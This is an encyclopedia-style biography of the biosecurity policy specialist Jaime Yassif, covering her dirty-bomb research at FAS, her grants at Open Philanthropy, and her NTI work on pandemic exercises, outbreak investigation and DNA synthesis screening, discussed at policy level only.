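# Jaime Yassif: career in biosecurity and work on AI-enabled biological risk

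## Scientific training and early work in security policy

Jaime Yassif is an American biophysicist who became a specialist in biosecurity policy. She has worked for the US Defense and Health Departments and run the first biosecurity grant programme at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where she recommended about $40 million of grants. She also led the biological programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation in Washington, until she stepped down at the end of 2025. In August 2026, NTI listed her as former staff on its page *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, said she had since served as a consultant, and gave her affiliation as Technology Governance Solutions, LLC.

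Biosecurity means preventing the deliberate misuse, theft or release of dangerous biological agents and knowledge, for example by locking laboratory freezers or checking who is ordering DNA. This is difficult largely because of dual-use research, which has legitimate aims but produces results that someone could also use to cause harm. A global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is a biological event, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, large enough to do lasting damage to human civilisation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Yassif said she thinks engineered pathogens are more likely than natural ones to cause such an event, at least in the long term, though she acknowledged that the evidence is inconclusive.

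Her published biographies leave out many years. The table marks those entries as undated and adds whatever limits other records allow.

| Degree or post | Institution | Date |
|---|---|---|
| BA, biology | Swarthmore College | Undated |
| MA, science and security | King's College London | Undated; by 2012 |
| PhD, biophysics | University of California, Berkeley | 2012, from one index |
| Policy analyst | Federation of American Scientists | By March 2002 until at least September 2004 |
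| Workshop organiser | NTI (first spell) | Undated; before the Tsinghua fellowship |
| Fellow | Tsinghua University, Beijing | 2005, six months in China |
| Fellow | Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity | 2012 |
| Science and technology policy advisor | US Defense Department, with work at the Health Department | Undated; before Open Philanthropy |
| Program officer | Open Philanthropy | Had left by 2018 |
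| Several posts, the last as vice president | NTI | 2019 to the end of 2025 |

*Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Class of 2018* (2018), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists her as a former program officer at Open Philanthropy, so she had left by then. The 2019 date comes from NTI's announcement *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*. NTI also credits her with work for the London think tank Chatham House and for Connecting Organizations for Regional Disease Surveillance, again without giving years.

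### Dirty bombs and their clean-up

Yassif's first policy work was on dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material without causing a nuclear explosion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington group founded by veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project, studied how serious the threat was. Its president, Henry Kelly, presented the results to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 6 March 2002. Kelly (2002), in *Dirty Bombs*, credited the analysis to Michael Levi, Robert Nelson and Yassif, but did not say who did which part.

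Kelly told the senators that the threat was credible, because thousands of American sites held radioactive material and many might not guard it well enough against determined thieves. Such an attack would kill far fewer people than even a crude nuclear weapon. The larger harm would be contamination, which could force people out of city districts and cost a great deal to clean up. The team admitted that its damage estimates might be wrong by a factor of ten.

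Most of the proposed remedies were routine. Kelly argued that owners guard radioactive sources while they are valuable but grow careless once the only cost left is disposal. An Energy Department project had already collected more than three thousand unwanted sources, but it lacked the money to keep up. Kelly asked Congress to fund it fully, to have regulators review licensing and inspection with theft in mind as well as accidents, and to pay for research into substitutes for radioactive materials in industry. He also wanted sensors at ports, airports and other transport hubs, and routine checks at scrapyards. To prepare for an attack, he called for training emergency and hospital staff under a clear management plan, and for new research on cleaning up a contaminated city.

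Yassif reviewed the available technology and the local and federal policies for cleaning up after a dirty bomb, according to the FAS web page *Dirty Bombs*. FAS warned there that conflicting standards and jurisdictions could prolong the chaos for years unless the government resolved the conflicts beforehand. Yassif presented the work in a talk to the American Physical Society. In September 2004 she told the *San Francisco Chronicle*, in remarks that FAS reproduced, that merely finding all the contamination could be close to impossible.

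According to Kelly, the Environmental Protection Agency would typically recommend abandoning an area if cleanup could not reduce the risk of death from cancer to about one in ten thousand. A limit that strict might force out residents who would rather accept the risk and stay, but a looser one might expose people to a risk they had never agreed to. In 2003 federal officials were drafting guidance that set no single limit and left the choice to a process involving local people and decision-makers. Public-interest and anti-nuclear groups objected that this would weaken existing protection. FAS wanted the debate to take place before an attack, but the government was slow to settle it. In *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2010), the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, was still calling for better preparation to recover from such attacks.

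Yassif continued her nuclear work by organising an international workshop for NTI on good practice in managing nuclear materials, then held a fellowship at Tsinghua University to study China's nuclear posture, according to *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Class of 2012* (Center for Biosecurity of UPMC, 2012). She began working on biological policy during her master's degree at King's College London, where she wrote her thesis in the War Studies Department on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no body to check that its members comply.

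### The Berkeley doctorate

Yassif returned to laboratory research for her doctorate at Berkeley, where she worked under the biophysicist Jan Liphardt. Her dissertation, *Quantitative Imaging in Cell Biology*, uses several kinds of microscopy to observe how molecules function.

One of the tools was the plasmon ruler, a pair of metal nanoparticles used to measure the distance between them. Light makes the electrons in each particle move back and forth. When the particles are close together, these movements affect each other and change the colour of the scattered light, so a researcher can detect a change in distance from a change in colour. Hill, in *Nanometrology*, describes the method as sensitive to distances on the scale of an atomic bond. Yassif joined two gold particles with a strand of RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions, and used them to study a bacterial protein.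 The protein binds to RNA to regulate the genes for making tryptophan, a building block of proteins.

The rest of the dissertation is about the nuclear pore, a large protein channel in the double membrane around the nucleus, where human cells keep their DNA. Everything that enters or leaves the nucleus passes through these pores. Small molecules drift through unaided, but larger cargo must first bind to a transport protein such as importin-β, which guides it through. Inside the nucleus, a second protein, Ran, in an energy-carrying form called RanGTP, binds to importin-β, causing it to release the cargo.

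Yassif was third of eight authors on *Importin-β modulates the permeability of the nuclear pore complex* (Lowe, Tang and colleagues, *eLife*, 2015). The team investigated whether importin-β, which biologists had generally treated as a carrier of proteins through nuclear pores, also forms part of the barrier that controls what passes through them. They made the outer membranes of human cells leaky so that they could choose which proteins reached the pores, and tagged importin-β with fluorescent labels. They estimated that about 73 per cent of the importin-β in a pore remained there for many minutes, even when RanGTP was present.

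The researchers then sent inert fluorescent proteins that cannot bind to importin-β through the pore. Adding importin-β slowed these proteins, and adding RanGTP as well sped them up again. A related transport protein had no strong effect, which counts against the simple explanation that importin-β slows them by crowding the channel. The slowing depended on Nup153, a protein on the pore's inner side. When the researchers cut its level by about 70 per cent, importin-β no longer slowed the inert proteins. In a test tube, importin-β and part of Nup153 clumped into large complexes, which RanGTP dissolved.

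From this, Lowe and colleagues proposed that the two proteins form a mesh across the inner part of the pore and that Ran loosens this mesh. The measurements support a role for importin-β in the barrier more firmly than they support the mesh, which the team inferred from purified proteins and images of treated cells. Two chapters of Yassif's dissertation indicate her share of the work. In them she measured how quickly importin-β comes and goes at the pore and mapped where it sits, and both lines of work appear in the paper.

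This research was in basic cell biology, not pathogens, and had no direct bearing on pandemics or weapons. The closest she came to those subjects was a 2009 paper she co-authored on the forces that unfold a protein of the anthrax toxin as it crosses a membrane, which is a problem in protein physics. For policy work, the training gave her a working scientist's understanding of experiments and a credential that helped her enter the field in Washington.

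The best available date for Yassif's doctorate is 2012, which comes only from the entry *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D* in Academic Tree, an online index of who trained whom. The Center for Biosecurity of UPMC still described her as a doctoral candidate in a yearbook dated December 2012, but the editors may have collected the fellows' biographies earlier in the year.

### Into government

While still at Berkeley, Yassif joined the first class of the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship. The Defense Department had wanted a programme to find and develop the next generation of people in the field. According to its *2012 Annual Report* (2012), the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC designed one and chose 25 fellows that April. They met officials and scientists in Washington and San Francisco, and toured the Pentagon and the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Yassif listed her interests as microbial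 forensics (tracing a germ to its source) and cooperation with biosecurity practitioners in Asia. Open Philanthropy, her later employer, would fund the fellowship with a three-year grant, as the UPMC Center for Health Security (2016) announced.

Andrew Weber, then the assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, wrote the welcome to the 2012 yearbook and sat on the fellowship's steering committee. Yassif later worked for him, but she told 80,000 Hours that a different programme, the Science and Technology Policy Fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), was "what got me into US government". The AAAS fellowship places people with advanced scientific training in the federal government.

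At the Defense Department, she was a science and technology policy advisor. According to NTI, she worked on East Asian security and oversight of Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme that works with other countries to secure or destroy weapons of mass destruction and related materials. Its biological arm helps partner governments strengthen human and animal health services and guard against outbreaks of any origin. Her published biographies do not attribute any particular decision or policy from this period to her.

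At the Department of Health and Human Services, Yassif worked on the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of countries begun in 2014 to better prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. According to NTI, she helped lay the groundwork for the partnership's steering group and for the World Health Organization's (WHO) Joint External Evaluation.

A Joint External Evaluation is a voluntary inspection of how well a country could handle a health emergency. The government first grades itself. A team of foreign experts then visits for about a week, reviews the evidence with national officials and agrees with them on a score for each of roughly fifty indicators, grouped into 19 areas such as laboratories, disease surveillance, immunisation, and biosafety and biosecurity. A score of 1 means no capacity, 2 limited, 3 developed, 4 demonstrated and 5 sustainable, so a country whose sound system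 depends on outside money would struggle to score 5. The team also recommends priority actions for each area. Because each indicator is scored separately, a health ministry can see where it is weak.

WHO introduced the evaluation in 2016, after members of the Global Health Security Agenda had piloted their own outside assessment. "Groundwork" most likely refers to that pilot, to which many officials in several governments contributed. The claim about Yassif's part comes from her later employer and does not include designing the scoring system.

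### Her view of careers in the field

Yassif told 80,000 Hours that at FAS she had tried to shape what government did while it remained "a bit of a black box" to her. After working in government and leaving, she felt much more effective because she understood how it worked. She recommends spending a year or two in a government or an international body, even for people who do not want to stay and even if they achieve little while they are there.

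Yassif reasons that government officials can sometimes write policy, given the right post and a sympathetic superior, but have to satisfy many other offices and seldom have time for research. People at non-profits have that time and can speak freely, but must persuade others to act. She says that moving between the two gives a person contacts in both and a better sense of what to ask for. This is her own account of her career, given while she was recruiting for NTI, but it fits her clean-up work at FAS, which had identified a problem that only officials could fix.

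She was also finding it hard to hire the people she most wanted, who could follow the technical detail of biology or computing, write well, and understand the international institutions that make policy. She argued that such people are scarce partly because the field had little money until recently and so offered few careers, and partly because universities and employers push people into either science or policy. An academic who combines the two fits neither a biology department nor a political science department. She suggested that donors fund university posts that span both fields, and she pointed to the AAAS fellowship as a route that already works. She also noted that very few people apply the traditional tools of international security, such as deterrence and the study of what states intend, to biological weapons, a gap she thought was even more neglected.

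## Funding biosecurity at Open Philanthropy

Yassif left government for Open Philanthropy in 2016. It was then a joint project of GiveWell, which looks for effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, wrote in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that she arrived in "mid-2016". *New Team Members*, which announced her hiring, lists another recruit as due in August, so she had probably started by July.

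### The job and the reasons for it

Open Philanthropy advertised the new post in *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*. It sought a recognised expert, ideally with ten years of relevant experience and five in a leadership role, but set no strict requirement. Yassif had finished her doctorate about four years earlier. Open Philanthropy expected to spend $10–15 million a year at first, and more if the new officer kept finding good opportunities.

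A program officer writes a strategy, looks for organisations that fit it, investigates them and recommends grants. Each of Yassif's recommendations needed approval from Karnofsky and Tuna, and the recipient usually still had to pass checks and sign an agreement. For the largest grant, Yassif talked several times with the organisation's leaders, read material they sent and asked other experts about its work. The funder published its reasons for grants, usually in a text that the investigator had reviewed but not written, and that the recipient's staff had also seen. These write-ups are good evidence of what the funder believed, but they are not independent assessments.

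Open Philanthropy's interest in pandemics grew out of a wider concern about catastrophes that could change the course of civilisation. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) argues that a severe enough disaster might permanently worsen humanity's future or even cause extinction. According to the job advertisement, a natural pathogen that was both deadly and highly contagious could kill many millions of people, and synthetic biology might in time add new dangers through accident or malice. The field also received little philanthropic funding, although the US government spent nearly $6 billion on it in 2012, according to Open Philanthropy's early review, *Biosecurity*.

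In 2017 the journal *Health Security* published a set of articles on what should count as a global catastrophic biological risk. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, by then Yassif's largest grantee, proposed a working definition that covered disasters that governments and the private sector together could not contain, with no minimum number of deaths. The same issue included Yassif's two-page contribution, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*.

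The grants reflect her concern with engineered pathogens. A common argument in the field is that evolution favours germs that spread but doesn't tend to make them as destructive as possible, whereas a person could design one to do harm. Open Philanthropy's *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine — International Meeting on Governance*, which names Yassif as the investigator, adds that more people may become able to start a pandemic as biotechnology improves and spreads, and that many of the countries expanding their research lack adequate safeguards.

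Yassif first made grants to organisations that staff already knew and that could use the money immediately. She then helped set three priorities, which Karnofsky listed as assessing the risks, managing the dangers of advancing biotechnology, and building up independent policy research and advocacy. Most of the money went to the third.

### Where the money went

According to NTI's biography, Yassif recommended and managed about $40 million in grants. The grants below total $38.1 million, so they probably account for nearly all of it. The last column includes her name only where it appears on the grant's own page.

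| Date | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Named investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense | $1,300,000 | – |
| October 2016 | Johns Hopkins: Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity | $2,744,000 | – |
| October 2016 | Stanford: Megan Palmer's policy research | $643,415 | – |
| January 2017 | Johns Hopkins: general support and catastrophic risks | $16,000,000 | – |
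| By February 2017 | Blue Ribbon Study Panel: top-up | $500,000 | – |
| February 2017 | NTI: planning the Global Health Security Index | $476,859 | – |
| March 2017 | Georgetown University: general support | $3,500,000 | – |
| May 2017 | National Academies: dual-use meeting | $452,545 | Yassif |
| 2017 | BioBricks Foundation: biosecurity at a Singapore conference | $152,950 | Yassif |
| October 2017 | NTI: biosecurity programme | $6,000,000 | Yassif |
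| November 2017 | InterAcademy Partnership: event at a Biological Weapons Convention meeting | $14,605 | Yassif |
| Undated | Blue Ribbon Study Panel: two-year renewal | $2,588,162 | Yassif |
| June 2018 | Johns Hopkins ($127,600) and SynBioBeta ($42,000): conference activities | $169,600 | Yassif |
| July 2018 | NTI: Global Health Security Index | $3,556,773 | Yassif |

Johns Hopkins received about $18.9 million, or 47 per cent of the $40 million, and NTI received $10 million, or 25 per cent. Together with Georgetown and the Blue Ribbon panel, which lobbies Congress and the executive branch for better biodefence, they received about 97 per cent of the money in the table.

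The $16 million for Johns Hopkins was spread over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security — Biosecurity, Global Health Security* (2017) called the centre the leading American think tank in the field, a judgement based largely on Yassif's opinion. The centre had been influential around the time of the 2001 anthrax attacks, but Open Philanthropy saw less clear evidence of this in later years. It blamed waning government interest, tight funding and the centre's reliance on government contracts, which took up senior staff's time and made frank advice harder to give.

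The grant was worth $5.3 million a year but was expected to raise the centre's annual budget by only $2.7 million, from $5.3 million to about $8 million. Roughly half of it replaced other income. About $1.5 million a year let staff turn down work they thought less important, and $1.3 million partly replaced support from the centre's former host, UPMC.

Open Philanthropy had reservations about the centre, which gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did and planned to spend only about a third of its money and staff time on them. Open Philanthropy accepted this because the systems used for ordinary outbreaks, such as disease surveillance, also help stop the worst ones. It also warned that some work on catastrophic risks might be controversial, and that any organisation growing so fast might struggle.

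The fellowship grant replaced Defense Department funding. According to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security — Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative*, the department had paid for the first five years and did not plan to renew its support, for reasons unrelated to the fellowship's quality. Open Philanthropy thought the shortage of trained people would limit everything else it wanted to do. Its favourable view of the fellowship again rested partly on the opinion of Yassif, who it disclosed was a 2012 alumna.

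The National Academies used their grant for a meeting of scientists, officials, funders and policy experts on how countries govern dual-use research. They first wanted to find out what rules existed, since there was little international agreement, and eventually to influence policy. Several small grants similarly aimed to bring scientists into the discussion early. For example, Longterm Wiki's *BioBricks Foundation — Biosecurity Activities at SB7.0*, a copy of the funder's grant record, describes a fellowship for 30 early-career participants at a synthetic biology conference in Singapore.

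Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support* explains the grant partly by Yassif's particular confidence in Elizabeth Cameron, a former White House official who had just taken charge of NTI's biological programme. It also cites NTI's record of working with foreign governments on nuclear security. The main doubt was whether NTI could hire quickly enough to carry out its plans. The $6 million included biosecurity work in China, with no separate sum for it. NTI also credits Yassif's grants with starting work in India, but does not say which grant paid for it or what the work achieved.

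### Clade X

One product of this funding was Clade X, a tabletop exercise that Johns Hopkins held in Washington on 15 May 2018. In a tabletop exercise, officials and experts talk through a fictional crisis to find gaps in their preparations. The table lists no separate grant for Clade X, so the money probably came from the centre's general support.

The players acted as senior US officials convened by the National Security Council. They included the former senators Tom Daschle and Jim Talent, and Julie Gerberding, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the story, an extremist group that wanted to shrink the human population had released an engineered virus, and cases appeared first in Germany and Venezuela. The players debated travel restrictions, overwhelmed hospitals and who should get scarce medical supplies, while the search for a vaccine dragged on. After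 twenty months, the fictional death toll was about 150 million worldwide.

Johns Hopkins drew six recommendations from the exercise. It said the United States should be able to produce vaccines and drugs against a new pathogen within months, and should have a plan for using all its hospitals and clinics in a catastrophe. It also called for a stronger national public health system, better global health security, an international approach to research that could increase pandemic risk, and a security community prepared for epidemics.

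COVID-19 exposed several of these weaknesses less than two years later. The exercise therefore seems to have focused on the right problems, though experts had been pointing out most of them for years. The designers assumed the death toll, so it is little evidence of how likely such an event is. It is also hard to trace any policy to Clade X. American vaccines arrived within a year of COVID-19's appearance, but they grew out of much older research and a very large emergency programme.

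### The Global Health Security Index

NTI built the Index with Johns Hopkins and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research business, and modeled it on NTI's earlier index of nuclear security. The planning grant paid for a draft framework, an international panel of experts and trial data from four countries. NTI announced when the main grant arrived that the Index would use only public information. It could therefore score every country without asking permission, unlike the Joint External Evaluation, but a government might lose points if it had a real capability and published little about it.

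The first edition, released in October 2019, covered 195 countries. Researchers answered 140 questions about each, such as whether it had a published plan for responding to epidemics. They combined the answers into scores for six categories:

- preventing the emergence or release of pathogens
- detecting and reporting outbreaks
- responding quickly
- the health system
- compliance with international norms
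- the wider risk environment, including political stability

A weighted average then gave each country a total from 0 to 100. The world average was 40.2, and the authors concluded that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

Within months, both countries were among those with the most recorded COVID-19 deaths. On 26 February 2020, President Donald Trump had held up the ranking at a White House briefing as evidence that the United States was ready. Several early studies found that the scores did not predict national outcomes, or even that countries with higher scores fared worse. These comparisons were seriously flawed because rich countries tend to score well but also have older populations, which the virus hit hardest, and count cases and deaths more completely.

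A larger study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), tried to correct for such differences. It estimated infections and the share of infected people who died in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, it found no meaningful link between either measure and the Index. Infection rates were lower, however, where people trusted their government and one another. The study estimated that, if this link was causal, raising trust between people everywhere to Denmark's level might have cut global infections by about 40 per cent.

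In *The U.S. and COVID-19* (2020), the Index's developers had replied to the early criticism. They argued that the Index measures what a country has available, which its leaders may fail to use. They also pointed out that the United States had scored poorly on access to health care, a weakness hidden by its high total. This is a fair defence of the data but a weaker one of the ranking. If leadership and public trust can outweigh everything else, a government can learn little from a single total about how it will fare, and a high total may falsely reassure it.

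Later work gave the developers firmer support. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), writing in *BMJ Global Health*, compared the scores with excess deaths in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021. Excess deaths are those above the number expected in normal times, so they include COVID-19 deaths that a country failed to record. After the researchers also adjusted for age, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, though the United States still did worse than its score suggested. Several of the researchers had helped build the Index. The two large studies measured different outcomes with different adjustments, and neither can show that preparedness caused a better or worse result. The Index seems more useful as a list of specific gaps than as a forecast of which countries will cope.

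### Did the grants rebuild the field?

NTI says that Yassif's grants "rebuilt the field", and the same words appear in her December 2021 witness biography for Congress and in NTI's announcement of her promotion to vice president. The repetition adds no independent support, because all three sources describe her as an NTI employee or former employee and NTI was the second-largest recipient of the grant money.

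Before 2016, biosecurity had few private donors, its best-known think tank depended on government contracts, and its main fellowship was about to lose its sponsor. Yassif's grants raised that think tank's budget by about half, kept the fellowship going and helped NTI expand its biological programme. The funding continued after she left. Good Ventures' *CHS — Biosecurity, Global Health Security, Global Catastrophic Risks (2019)* records a further $19.5 million for Johns Hopkins in September 2019, including money for the fellowship.

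This evidence concerns the health of a few organisations, most of them American. Open Philanthropy's $40 million is also small compared with the billions budgeted for government programmes in the field. Open Philanthropy had given the Blue Ribbon panel $300,000 in April 2015, before Yassif arrived, and had already planned to spend millions more each year. Another program officer would have had a similar budget and might well have chosen to fund Johns Hopkins too. In Open Philanthropy's review of 2016, Karnofsky wrote that it could not yet point to any tangible impact from its biosecurity grants, most of which were only months old. COVID-19 then brought attention and money from many sources, which makes the effect of the earlier grants very hard to isolate.

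The grants' effect on the field can't be tested fairly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. It is reasonable to credit Yassif with giving several independent organisations stable funding when few others would, but it is unknown whether this made a catastrophe less likely.

### The move to NTI

In November 2018, Open Philanthropy granted NTI a further $1,904,942 over three years to reduce global catastrophic biological risks. NTI announced the grant together with Yassif's appointment as a senior fellow "to implement new projects funded by this grant". Her work would include strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention and reducing biological threats from powerful actors. Yassif had recommended about $10 million for NTI while working at Open Philanthropy, which was now funding her projects there.

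Open Philanthropy lists Claire Zabel, another staff member, as the investigator for this grant. This is consistent with Yassif having had no part in the decision, but the grant page does not mention her or any recusal. NTI's announcement does not mention that Yassif had run Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme. The omission stands out because Open Philanthropy had disclosed a weaker connection, her time as a fellow, when it funded the fellowship.

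Moves between funders and grantees are common in a field this small, and Yassif knew the work she was hired to do. Nothing on either organisation's page suggests that she steered money towards a job for herself, but neither page gives the date when she and NTI began to discuss the post. That date is important because Open Philanthropy awarded the main Index grant, which she investigated, only four months before the new one.

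## Preventing engineered pandemics at the Nuclear Threat Initiative

Yassif joined NTI's biological programme, NTI | bio, in 2019 as a senior fellow. Beth Cameron led the programme until early 2021, when she moved to the White House. NTI then appointed Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, as interim vice president. Yassif was still a senior fellow when she testified to Congress in December 2021. Within a few months, NTI promoted her twice, first to senior director and lead scientist and then to vice president, putting her in charge of all its biological work.

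Yassif's second promotion, to vice president, probably came in April or May 2022. NTI's notice of it is undated, but it appears on *Cathy Gwin*, an NTI page listing a communications director's announcements, just after an item on a nuclear security conference held in Vienna at the end of March. NTI was calling Yassif vice president by late May.

### Intent and capabilities

Yassif explained her strategy most fully in a late 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. She thinks states and smaller groups call for different methods. A determined government can buy equipment and hire scientists, and outsiders can do little more than slow it down, though they may be able to convince it that a weapons programme is not worth having, which NTI calls "shaping intent". Terrorists are harder to deter but usually have less money and fewer trained people. For them, and for careless laboratories, the aim is "constraining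 capabilities", or making dangerous work harder to do.

Yassif saw three reasons a state might start a programme. It might fear that a rival already has one. It might want a cheap way to offset an enemy's stronger conventional forces, and expect to escape blame for using it. Or scientists and officials inside a large bureaucracy might push for the work to win budgets, even if the country's leaders do not want it.

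She proposed three remedies. More transparency about biological research would calm unfounded suspicions and help expose real violations. Better attribution, meaning credibly establishing who caused an outbreak, would make it harder to attack in secret. Accountability would then make the culprit face consequences. She did not want to rely on American military force, which comes late, kills innocent people and lacks legitimacy in much of the world.

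Yassif knew from her master's thesis that the history of transparency was discouraging. In 1991, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began studying ways to verify compliance. They later spent years negotiating a protocol, until the United States withdrew from the talks in 2001. Yassif called it "facile" to put all the blame on Washington. She drew on an account by Kenneth Ward, who she believed had been an American negotiator, but acknowledged that he was not neutral.

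On this account, the members wanted incompatible things. Many developing countries sought technology, financial help and looser export controls. Some governments wanted to define violations by a list of agents and quantities, which might have made anything not on the list seem permitted. Others wanted inspections to go through the UN Security Council, where a few countries hold vetoes. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a deal.

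When Yassif gave the interview, the treaty had a support staff of three and a budget of $1.5 million a year, about the cost of running one McDonald's restaurant. NTI kept working on the problem and in 2024 held a workshop on transparency for more than 30 experts, according to its *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*.

Accountability was the least developed part of the strategy. Yassif told 80,000 Hours that nobody was pursuing a policy on it and that she had no clear answer. She mentioned financial penalties, diplomatic isolation and military action, but doubted whether a country should be punished for an honest accident. She also thought suspicion alone would damage a country's reputation. This damage may not deter a government that already accepts being an outcast, so the strategy is weakest against the states most likely to break the rules.

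### The Munich exercises

NTI used tabletop exercises to show senior leaders where the international system was weak. It held the first in February 2019 on the eve of the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and security officials. The second took place at the conference in February 2020, as COVID-19 was beginning to spread. Yassif helped design and run it, according to UN Dispatch's *Biological Weapons Still a Huge Global Threat*.

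In the story, an engineered influenza virus spreads from Aplea, a fictional country with a growing biotechnology industry. Investigators eventually find that it escaped by accident from a laboratory doing secret weapons research. More than 50 million people die.

*Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Cameron, Yassif and colleagues, 2020) recommended a way to investigate outbreaks whose origin is unclear and a new international body to reduce the risks of biotechnology. It also recommended that countries share more about their research through written reports, site visits and scientific exchanges. NTI's staff wrote these recommendations after the exercise, and the players did not necessarily endorse them. NTI and the World Economic Forum, which brings together business and political leaders, had already suggested the new body at Davos a month before the exercise. The exercise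 was therefore partly a way to win support for ideas that NTI already had.

In the third exercise, on 17 March 2021, 19 participants discussed a fictional attack in which terrorists released an engineered strain of monkeypox in May 2022, causing a pandemic that killed about 270 million people. In May 2022, doctors actually did begin finding monkeypox in many countries where it did not normally spread, and social media users shared NTI's report as a sign that someone had known about the outbreak in advance or planned it. One news site, St Vincent Times, ran a description of the exercise under the headline *Monkeypox Was a Table-Top Simulation in March 2021*.

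NTI answered with a public statement and a list of questions and answers. It called the timing a coincidence, pointed out that the risks of monkeypox had been known for years, and said it had seen no good evidence that the real virus was engineered.

The match is poor evidence of foreknowledge. Nigeria had been reporting cases since 2017, and travellers had carried the virus to Britain and other countries before the exercise, so it was an obvious choice for a near-future scenario. The real outbreak was also far milder than the fictional one. When WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, it had counted about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths. Johns Hopkins had faced similar accusations over a coronavirus exercise held in October 2019. Planners choose plausible diseases and dates to make exercises useful, so a scenario will occasionally resemble a later outbreak.

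NTI held a fourth exercise online in February 2022, again about an outbreak that grows into a pandemic.

### Investigating outbreaks of unknown origin

NTI proposed the Joint Assessment Mechanism to address the problem at the centre of the Aplea story, which was how to investigate an outbreak when nobody knows whether it came from nature, an accident or an attack. Neither of the existing arrangements works well in that situation. WHO is experienced in investigating natural outbreaks and has some legal authority to look into unnatural events, but it has little experience of doing so. The UN Secretary-General can order an investigation through the Secretary-General's Mechanism when someone alleges a deliberate attack, but a government may have good reason for suspicion without being ready to accuse another of using a weapon.

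Yassif wanted a permanent procedure within the UN to cover such cases. It would include a list of scientists trained and tested in advance, along with support teams ready to travel and laboratories ready to analyse samples. The rules would also specify beforehand what mix of expertise each team needed. She hoped that making these choices before a crisis would leave governments less room to fight over them during one.

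Deciding what should trigger an investigation was harder. The UN might never use the mechanism if the threshold were too high, but governments could demand investigations to embarrass rivals if it were too low. Yassif leaned towards giving the decision to the Secretary-General, who can draw on the whole UN system and has some standing above national disputes. She worked on the plan with Angela Kane, a former head of the UN's disarmament office, and they set up one working group on technical questions and another on political ones.

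Yassif did not want the new mechanism to compete with the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the UN had used for chemical weapons but, as of the interview, never for biological ones. She thought the existing mechanism could mount an investigation if asked, but guessed that it needed five to ten times as much money.

The plan appears to have remained a proposal. It also does not settle what would happen if a government refused to admit investigators or withheld records. WHO set up a scientific advisory group on the origins of new pathogens in 2021, and in June 2025 the group reported that it still could not determine where COVID-19 came from, partly because China had not provided information it had requested. Yassif told 80,000 Hours that she thought a natural origin more likely but an accident plausible. A trained team could start sooner and might be more widely trusted, but it would face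 the same refusal. The mechanism might still have some deterrent effect if other countries took a refusal as a sign of guilt.

### DNA screening and IBBIS

To constrain capabilities, Yassif wanted checks at every stage of research. Funders would consider the security risks before paying for a project, universities and companies would oversee the work, suppliers would check their customers, and journals would review papers for dangerous information before publishing them. She argued that governments move too slowly to do this alone, so the scientists and companies developing the technology should build in safeguards from the start.

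Scientists win grants and promotions for striking results rather than caution. Some private investors told NTI that they would ask companies only to obey the law, because extra checks might put them at a disadvantage. Yassif proposed a joint pledge by funders to review projects for biosecurity, and a "seal of approval" for responsible laboratories, like the certificates given to environmentally friendly buildings.

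Yassif chose to start with DNA synthesis screening because the task was clear and many companies already did it. Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA online. A company that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous agents and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. In 2021 no country required screening by law. The best estimate she had heard was that companies covering about 80 per cent of the market did it voluntarily.

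Screening costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less. NTI and the World Economic Forum therefore worked with experts on the Common Mechanism, a shared tool intended to make screening cheaper and faster and to raise its standard. Yassif also wanted manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, to build in screening before the machines became common.

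80,000 Hours raised a familiar objection with Yassif, that if even one company does not screen, anyone with bad intentions can go there. She replied that such a company would soon become known and come under pressure, and that it could not build a lasting business on criminals. Intelligence agencies would also have far fewer orders to watch. This is a good argument for wider coverage, but it depends on someone watching the companies that still do not screen. A small supplier with mostly honest customers could survive for years without being noticed.

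NTI planned a new organisation to run the Common Mechanism and later take on the other stages of research. This became the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). It is independent and non-governmental so that it can move faster than a UN agency, but Yassif wanted it to work closely with WHO and the officials who support the Biological Weapons Convention. Others also contributed to the work, including Jake Jordan, who launched NTI's wider biosecurity innovation initiative and led it from 2018 to 2020, according to NTI.

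IBBIS started later than planned. Yassif hoped to launch it by the end of 2022. In October 2022, NTI named Piers Millett as IBBIS's first executive director, according to a copy of the announcement kept by Longterm Wiki. A year later, Yassif told Congress that the launch was still to come. IBBIS opened in Geneva in early 2024 and took over the Common Mechanism, which it offers as free software.

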